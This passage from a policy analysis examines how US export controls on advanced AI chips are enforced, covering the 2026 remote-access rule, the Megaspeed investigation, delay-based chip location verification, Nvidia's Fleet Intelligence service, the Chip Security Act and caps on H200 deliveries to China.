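Suppliers must also look for warning signs, or "red flags", and resolve them before they sell. In May 2025 the Bureau told suppliers to treat a data centre as a red flag if it rents out chips to train AI models for companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau was concerned that the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The guidance also advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according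 to The National Law Review (2026). A seller that ignores a red flag will struggle to claim ignorance later. But the seller decides whether the customer's explanation is good enough, and it has an interest in making the sale.

The supplier or the government can visit the customer after delivery. Visitors can count the chips, check their serial numbers and ask to see customer accounts, but they can't tell what a rented chip is computing by looking at it. Visits abroad tend to need the host country's help. When the Bureau's agents checked a data centre operator in Singapore in June 2025, Singaporean law enforcement officials went with them.

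### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could rent them in other countries, and it was unclear whether this broke US law. In October 2023 the Bureau had barred exports of the chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had not been big markets for advanced chips, but they became regular top-ten importers. The National Law Review suggests that smuggling probably accounted for part of this change. Data centres in the region were also openly serving Chinese customers. In a November 2026 letter, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on Nvidia chips overseas, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed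 Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which came into force on 19 November while the public could still comment on it. A supplier must get a licence before it sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre is giving, or will give, a large amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, and operators can't avoid it by splitting the chips between several linked sites. The Bureau decides applications case by case. As The National Law Review points out, the new control does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported them.

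In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding the facts. The rule also sets out what a supplier should do to show that it lacked knowledge. It must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to give it to the Bureau. Those checks must establish whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. The Bureau wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule by reorganising or spinning off a subsidiary.

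The rule also covers access through intermediaries, including customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For example, a Singaporean start-up with only Singaporean shareholders might rent 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese bank. An ownership check would find nothing wrong, because the start-up is connected to the bank only by a contract. The data centre would have to see the start-up's contracts to discover the breach, and the chip supplier would have to learn about them from the data centre.

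If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag. Unless the supplier can resolve the problem, it is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use and needs a licence to go ahead. This makes the supplier's task much easier, because it only has to notice that the data centre hasn't answered, rather than prove that a Chinese company is renting the chips. Some honest operators will lose business because they promised their customers confidentiality. Dishonest ones may learn to send a complete set of false records, which are much harder to spot than a refusal.

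### After the chips have arrived

An operator needs a new licence for chips it already has if it starts providing restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. This applies even if the operator took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster. An exporter that supplies the chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions.

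Usually only the operator knows that its customers have changed. The supplier can ask again when the operator places a new order. Until then, the Bureau has to rely on visits, informants and what its investigators can find in records.

The rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips, whoever will rent them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but someone in the transaction must report the shipments to the Bureau, monthly according to Katten. The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. This threat gives the Malaysian government a reason to police its own data centres, which it can do more easily than an American chip company can. But an honest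 Malaysian operator may lose its supply because of what its neighbours do, which gives it less reason to keep its own promises.

The same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, a programme under which the Bureau could approve data centres in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Under the version that the Biden administration adopted in January 2025 but never enforced, approved operators would have had to meet conditions on access and security. A programme like this would suit safety commitments well, because operators would have a valuable status to lose and the Bureau could review that status regularly.

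### The argument over legal authority

The Bureau's power to make the rule is in dispute. It had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the new rule appears to expand the Bureau's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, since it regulates a service that foreign companies provide. The Bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such services.

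The Bureau of Industry and Security now claims that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered renting chips, at least where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre. If so, some operators have been breaking US law for three years without realising it. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the government's assertions about past deals "contestable". *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau's announcement, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the 2026 rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, for *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), that he had never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau had not written. The Bureau therefore has to enforce a rule that it may not have wanted.

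If a court found that the Bureau can control goods but not services, the duty on foreign operators would probably be more vulnerable than the duty on sellers, because sending a chip abroad is clearly an export. Such a ruling would also matter for AI safety, because requiring cloud companies to rent large numbers of chips only to developers who test their models would regulate the same service and need much the same authority.

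### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to predict what a shopper might buy or a viewer might watch next. The Bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as the advanced AI models that the rule is meant to restrict. This may well be right, but the exemption makes the rule much harder to enforce.

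Under the end-use condition, a Chinese company can rent any number of chips without a licence if it uses them for recommendations, but needs a licence above the threshold if it uses them to train a chatbot. The data centre must therefore know what the chips are doing, as well as who is renting them and how many they have. Its accounts show the customer and the number of chips, although the customer's stated identity may be false.

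Suppose a Chinese video company rents 3,000 H100s in Malaysia, about four times the threshold, and says it needs them to train a model that recommends videos to its users. Training a language model would be much the same process, except that the company would feed in text instead of records of what people have watched. In both cases, the operator would see the same customer, the same 3,000 chips and a large electricity bill.

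An operator that studied the chips closely might find some differences between running a recommender and training a language model. Many recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in enormous tables of users and products, so they use memory and power in a different pattern. But newer recommenders often have the same basic design as language models. The customer could also run a real recommender during the day and train a language model at night.

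Alibaba and ByteDance, the two companies in the reports that Cantwell cited, both have good reason to run huge recommender systems, since Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns TikTok. Both also develop advanced language models. If either said it was renting chips for recommendations, the claim would be plausible, and a supplier could not use a customer form or an ownership register to refute it.

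To enforce the exemption properly, someone would have to inspect the customer's software or set aside machines that run only approved programs. The alternative is to remove the exemption and require a licence for all large rentals to Chinese companies, which would be easier to enforce but would cover online shops as well as AI laboratories.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates data centres in Southeast Asia, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that some of them ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies. Ordinary customer checks can confirm that a large buyer has a registered business and real data centres, but they may not reveal whether it diverts chips.

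The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Commerce agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. These dates come from a November 2026 joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, as described in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

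Jensen Huang told senators that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, stopped shipments to Megaspeed after Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. The staff reported no evidence that chips had gone missing, but some equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation, and Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let them look inside all the boxes. Huang said he learned of Teter's decision later and could not remember when. He also did not know when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department.

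Huang said that equipment often stays in its boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets it up. Until the chips are running, software on them can't report anything, and an inspector who may not open a box can't tell whether the chips are still inside. Megaspeed may have had an innocent reason to refuse, such as a customer's demand for secrecy. But if the supplier's contract says that inspectors may open any box, the supplier doesn't need to know the reason, because refusing is itself a breach and only the buyer can be responsible for it.

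Even so, the boxes may not have been Nvidia's reason for acting. Huang gave that explanation, but the joint statement gives no reason for the decision. By then Nvidia had also received the government's request for records, which would have made any careful company wary of the customer.

A ban by one supplier also leaves gaps. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia banned it. RedState is a partisan site and gives no evidence for the claim, but McGuire also raised a good question about whether the ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International.

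The government could have closed such gaps by adding Megaspeed to its Entity List, which binds every exporter under US law, but it did not do so until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's own ban. The listing also covered six affiliates (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other agencies had wanted to list the company for months, but that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department (CBS News, *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*).

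The government's timeline does not explain why it could not have made the listing in the summer of 2025.

The central allegation remains unproven. Huang conceded that smugglers take Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up at data centres in Shanghai. The Justice Department is still investigating, and the joint statement announced no charges against the company. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export rules.

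The hearings also raised doubts about how seriously Nvidia had taken its checks. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. After hearing Teter, Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that made chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang admitted he had not told the board or the government about his relationship with Alice Huang, though he denied giving her sensitive information. Whether or not the relationship affected any sale, the person who approves a customer should not have a personal or financial reason to keep that customer.

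Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. In written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Suppliers could make a modest improvement by reporting every refused inspection to the government within days. If Megaspeed turned away Nvidia's staff, AMD and the server makers had no way of knowing unless somebody told them.

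### Which of these promises a supplier can enforce

A promise to admit inspectors comes closest to meeting all five requirements. The contract can state which rooms and boxes they may open and how much notice they must give. The supplier learns of a refusal at once and knows who refused. If the buyer wants more chips, the supplier can withhold them, but it is unclear whether it would. Nvidia gave up a customer worth billions of dollars, but only after government investigators had started asking about the account.

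A supplier can enforce a promise to disclose customers and their owners fairly well, because missing answers are easy to notice. False answers are harder to detect, so the supplier needs a right to check them against the operator's contracts and payment records. These audits are essential for enforcing limits on who may rent the chips. A data centre operator can see that one customer has 1,000 chips, but it may take an investigation to show that three customers with 300 chips each are fronts for the same company.

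| The buyer's promise | How a breach could come to light | Can a supplier enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the buyer nor its parent is a barred company | Company registers, lists and payment details | Mostly, though secret control can escape the check |
| The buyer discloses its customers and their owners | A missing or incomplete answer | Yes for refusals; false answers need an audit |
| The buyer admits inspectors | A refusal | Yes, while the buyer wants something more |
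| No barred company rents more than an agreed amount | The operator's accounts, contracts and payment records | Only with regular audits of the operator |
| Customers use the chips only for a permitted purpose | Inspection of the software, or an informant | No, unless someone can see what the chips run |

Suppliers mostly cannot enforce promises about end use, because harmless and forbidden work can look alike from outside. A few uses do leave evidence elsewhere. For example, if a company published a language model and admitted training it on chips rented for recommendation systems, the supplier could act, but only after the training was over.

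A supplier might do better to replace some conditions on how chips are used with conditions on who uses them. It could require cloud companies to limit rentals of more than, say, 1,000 chips to developers on an approved list, instead of asking them to prevent dangerous training runs. Auditors could check a cloud company's accounts against the list without reading anyone's code. A government could keep the list and remove developers that refused to let outsiders test their models. But an approved developer could still use the chips for something it had not declared.

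## Verifying where the chips are

A buyer can promise to keep its chips at a declared site, such as a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. This is the continuing condition that suits a supplier best, because whether a chip is at the site doesn't depend on who is renting it or what it is computing. If chips are missing, the registered buyer has to account for them, so the supplier doesn't have to trace smuggled servers back through a series of brokers.

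Most other checks on chips depend on knowing where the chips are, although keeping a chip in a particular country does not in itself make any AI model safer. An inspector investigating a training run, for example, must know which building to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Searching would be hard because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to contain AI chips, and AI chips are difficult to tell from other computers at a distance.

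### Timing a signed reply

Satellite navigation would be the obvious way to locate a chip, but the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Delay-based verification instead measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers this the most promising approach. It works as follows:

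1. A "landmark" server, at a place the supplier has confirmed, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret stored inside it, and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Only a holder of that chip's key could have produced it, and nobody could have prepared it in advance, because the number was new.
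4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. A cautious supplier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, in case part of the route goes by radio.

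| Round trip | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km from the data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A straight fibre would carry the message there and back in 3 milliseconds. Real cables bend, and the chip needs time to sign, so the reply might take 8 milliseconds. That puts the chip within 800 km of Singapore, or 1,200 km on the cautious assumption. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland, though it could have moved to Indonesia.

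A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. Slow replies prove very little, because the network may have been busy, the message may have taken a roundabout route, or the owner may have delayed the reply on purpose. If a reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, which includes both Kuala Lumpur and Beijing. An owner can therefore make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer, as long as the key is safe.

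A supply condition should therefore make the buyer responsible for producing a fast reply. For example, it might require every chip to answer the Singapore server within 10 milliseconds at least once a week. The server could send hundreds of challenges and keep only the quickest reply, because congestion can only delay a reply. With several landmarks, the supplier can draw a circle around each and conclude that the chip is somewhere in the area where the circles overlap.

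The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out that a chip is in China only if the round trip took less than about 1.4 milliseconds, and the chip might need much of that time to sign its reply. Little published evidence shows how precise the method is in practice. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, with Google's cloud servers as landmarks, but gives no figure for its accuracy.

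The equipment would be cheap. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, though using existing cloud servers might reduce that.

### Protecting the key

Someone who extracted the chip's key could defeat this check by having a computer near the landmark answer for a chip in another country. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem. They could not establish how well the H100 protects its key, but they thought existing chips were probably insecure against the most capable governments. In 2024, they estimated that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop.

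It might be quicker to add a small secure processor beside each existing chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. But installing it would require physical access to every chip, so the supplier would first have to find the chips.

Most smugglers are not governments, and a weaker system may be enough to deter them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than those built into hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects because the smugglers would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is convincing if extracting each chip's key takes real effort, but less so if one technique works on every chip of the same model,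 because extracting more keys would then take little extra work.

Delay-based verification also can't find a chip that has been smuggled elsewhere. A smuggler in Shenzhen won't connect a stolen chip to a landmark server, so the supplier sees only that a chip it expected to be in Malaysia has stopped responding. Chips also stop responding when they break or the data centre loses its connection, and new ones can't respond until someone unpacks them. If 9,800 of a buyer's 10,000 chips respond on time, the supplier needs another way to find out what happened to the other 200.

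### Physical inspection

The most direct way to verify where chips are is to inspect the data centres. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, owners declare their data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors check a random sample in person. If chips might leave between visits, the inspectors can install security cameras and monitor the exits. Governments have accepted similar monitoring under nuclear treaties.

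Inspectors can detect large diversions by checking a fairly small sample of chips. Suppose a buyer has 5,000 chips on its register and has secretly sold 250 of them. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the buyer has sold only 50, the chance falls to about 45 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), so the inspector would need a larger sample or more visits.

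Inspection needs no new hardware, and it works on old chips, broken chips and, if the contract lets inspectors open the boxes, chips that have not yet been installed. But a government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect this political difficulty to be the main obstacle. Building the first register would also take a great deal of work, because millions of AI chips were already in use by 2024 and, as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to register, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

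Timing checks and inspections work well together. Timing checks can run every day at almost no cost, so inspectors can concentrate on chips that don't respond. Inspectors can also confirm which building the chips are in, which timing checks can't do.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a service that does some of this. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional way for customers to monitor their chips, and said in the announcement that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send the chips' operating data to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes its code so customers can see what it collects.

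The agent also helps check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the agent collects measurements from the chip, which the chip signs with a built-in certificate. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run every day, or whenever the customer asks. They work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so an H100 or H200 can report to the service but can't provide this proof.

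The technical introduction does not explain how the service locates a chip. In December 2025, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A customer would struggle to fake a short delay if Nvidia's server timed it, but might more easily falsify the delay if the customer's own machine measured and reported it.

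Customers can now download an inventory of their machines that carries Nvidia's digital signature, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. An export-control official could use the signature to confirm that the customer had not edited the list. But the signature would not reveal whether the reporting software had sent false information.

Nvidia has gradually made its Fleet Intelligence service less optional. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and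 Security. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its staff would keep visiting customers after delivery (Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*).

For comparison, 100,000 is about a seventh of the AI chips Nvidia shipped to China alone in the first half of 2026. The new requirement will raise the total, but it applies only to neoclouds. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips also reach China through universities.

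Nvidia can easily notice when a customer's agent stops reporting and identify the customer. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not stated the penalties, given a start date, or explained how it will verify locations during audits. Loss of partner status would be an obvious penalty. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

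### The Chip Security Act

A US law could require location checks from every chip company, not just Nvidia. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

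The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the customer's site, and the Commerce Department decides which to require. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists three main possibilities: inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. It cites MIT Technology Review's view that signals are the hardest to evade, and a September 2026 finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that they are also the cheapest. The Act could therefore produce a strong or weak system, depending on what the Department requires. A sworn statement from the buyer, for example, would add little to the end-use statements that suppliers already collect.

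Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, sensibly objects to the word "periodic" because a data centre that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The visits should therefore be random or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks the one-year deadline is too long. The original bill allowed 180 days, which some critics called unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, according to Transformer. That objection applies less to audits or a firmware update.

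The Chip Security Act would also require chip companies to report credible information that someone may have diverted their products, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This would help with the problem in the Megaspeed case, where other suppliers did not know what Nvidia's staff had seen.

The Act would not make chips stop working in the wrong country. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the Act should not be read as requiring them. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

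The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical details with them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Even so, the company's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible.

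The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. According to Eastland, Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, and he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add it. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, which could be as much as a third of China's total computing power. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, reports these figures without explaining Epoch's method.

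An earlier estimate put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, or 10 per cent of China's capacity for training models. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* says higher estimates would raise that share to 40 per cent, but it does not give the method either.

Direct evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia GPUs moving along trade routes in the region, according to Tom's Hardware. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, which is under investigation, but those purchases do not prove smuggling.

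The security firm Lava searched the internet for GPU monitoring software that owners had left open to the public. In October 2026, it reported 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, including 374 from the Blackwell generation, which the United States restricts. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that the chips could be elsewhere, because owners can route their traffic through China. Lava could also detect only GPUs with exposed monitoring software, so its count is of little use for estimating the total.

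Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent" and called smuggling a "nonfactor". But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have discovered. One case, in New York, involved $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers.

Uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled is a good argument for location checks. If every exported chip had to respond to a landmark server or appear at an inspection, the government could count those that did neither. It would still have to separate smuggled chips from broken ones, but it would no longer have to guess the number smuggled from court cases and trade records.

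### What location does not reveal

A chip can pass every location check while a barred company rents it for a forbidden purpose. The supplier learns that the chip is in Malaysia, for example, but not who is using it or what for.

Recent research on Chinese AI models shows why it matters to verify where chips are. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on the type of GPU. Will Depue, an American researcher, found that traces of this pattern can survive training. He tested his method on 24 models whose developers had said which chips they used, and it identified the chips correctly each time. He then found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*.

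The traces identify the type of chip, but not the country it was in. Location checks might have revealed that the chips were missing from the original buyers' data centres if smugglers had brought them to China, but every chip would have passed if the companies had rented them in Malaysia.

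## Caps on how much computing power a buyer holds

A supplier that knows how many chips a buyer has can also limit the number. It can use sales and rental records to track the performance of each chip, the number of chips delivered, and the computing power that a data centre rents to one class of customer, without knowing what the chips compute. The January 2026 rule on exports to China, which opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, caps both chip performance and the number of chips delivered. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds a cap on rented computing power.

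None of these limits is absolute, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security can still license exports that exceed them.

### A ceiling on each chip

The January rule requires each chip's TPP to be below 21,000 and also limits its memory bandwidth. The TPP figures in the table come from the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which also gives the number of each chip needed to exceed the November threshold of 12 million TPP.

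| Chip | Approximate TPP | Below the January TPP limit? | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | Yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | No | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | No | 223 |

AMD's MI325X is less than half a per cent below the limit, and the Bureau names it and the H200 as examples of chips the rule covers. The Bureau seems to have chosen the chips before it set the numbers.

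The independent American laboratory that tests each shipment measures the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, and the amount of memory packaged with it. The laboratory picks the sample, so the exporter can't set aside slow chips for testing. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell a faster chip under an old name. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the laboratory's clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another laboratory.

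A supplier can enforce a per-chip performance ceiling almost perfectly, but the ceiling does not limit the buyer's total computing power. For example, four H200s have a higher combined TPP than one B300. A buyer restricted to weaker chips can still build a large system, but has to pay for more chips, electricity and network equipment.

### A cap on deliveries

The January rule therefore also limits China to half the quantity of each product that American customers have received. Nvidia responded to earlier export limits by designing weaker chips for China, such as the H20. A useful side effect of the new rule is that a chip sold only in China would have an allowance of zero, because American customers would have received none.

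The exporter must submit its sales figures and certify that production for China won't use factory capacity that American customers need. It must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and list any remote users based in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

The US government can also count the chips itself. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the laboratory must test it in the United States, so the chips pass through American customs. The government collects a 25 per cent tariff there on advanced chips that are not for the US supply chain, according to Mondaq (2026). An exporter that wanted to understate its sales to China would therefore have to deceive customs as well. However, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the Chinese government worries about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips,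 partly because they travel through the United States.

Outside estimates of how many chips the rule allows differ because Nvidia's American sales are not public. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses an estimate that Nvidia has sold two million H200s in total. If 85 per cent went to American customers, China could buy 850,000. Including AMD's chips raises that to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, close to the 890,000 in IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. IFP (2026), another think tank, estimates the limit at up to one million chips, which would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply in 2026.

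Saif Khan, who worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, objected that the limit was far too high. He said the rule would allow about two million chips, as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company owned at the time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*. His total seems to be higher than CNAS's because it includes older chips. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the rule would allow about a million H200s and possibly another million H100s, since each product has its own allowance. CNAS assumes that the government will approve only the chips on which it collects the 25 per cent fee. The tariff doesn't cover the H100 because its memory is slower, so on that assumption Khan's total is about double what it should be. If the government approved everything the rule makes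 eligible, CNAS's figure would rise to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

Khan objects to the size of the cap, not to whether the government can enforce it. A larger cap is no harder to enforce, because a supplier can count to two million as reliably as to two thousand.

The January rule caps a whole country, so one Chinese company could in principle buy the entire allowance. In March 2026 US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each. Their full quotas would total 750,000 chips, somewhat below the lower estimates of the national cap.

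### What has reached China

So far, Beijing has limited deliveries more than Washington has. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, but Nvidia had delivered none by mid-May 2026. Engadget reports that the approved companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government.

Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said it was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000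 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or one of the reports may be wrong. The difference matters for a delivery cap because US export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so chips in a Hong Kong warehouse presumably count towards the allowance even though nobody is using them. A supplier's books show what it has delivered, which can be many more chips than the buyer is running.

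Nvidia has probably not come close to the cap, so nobody yet knows whether the Bureau would refuse a shipment that took Nvidia over it.

### A cap on rented computing power

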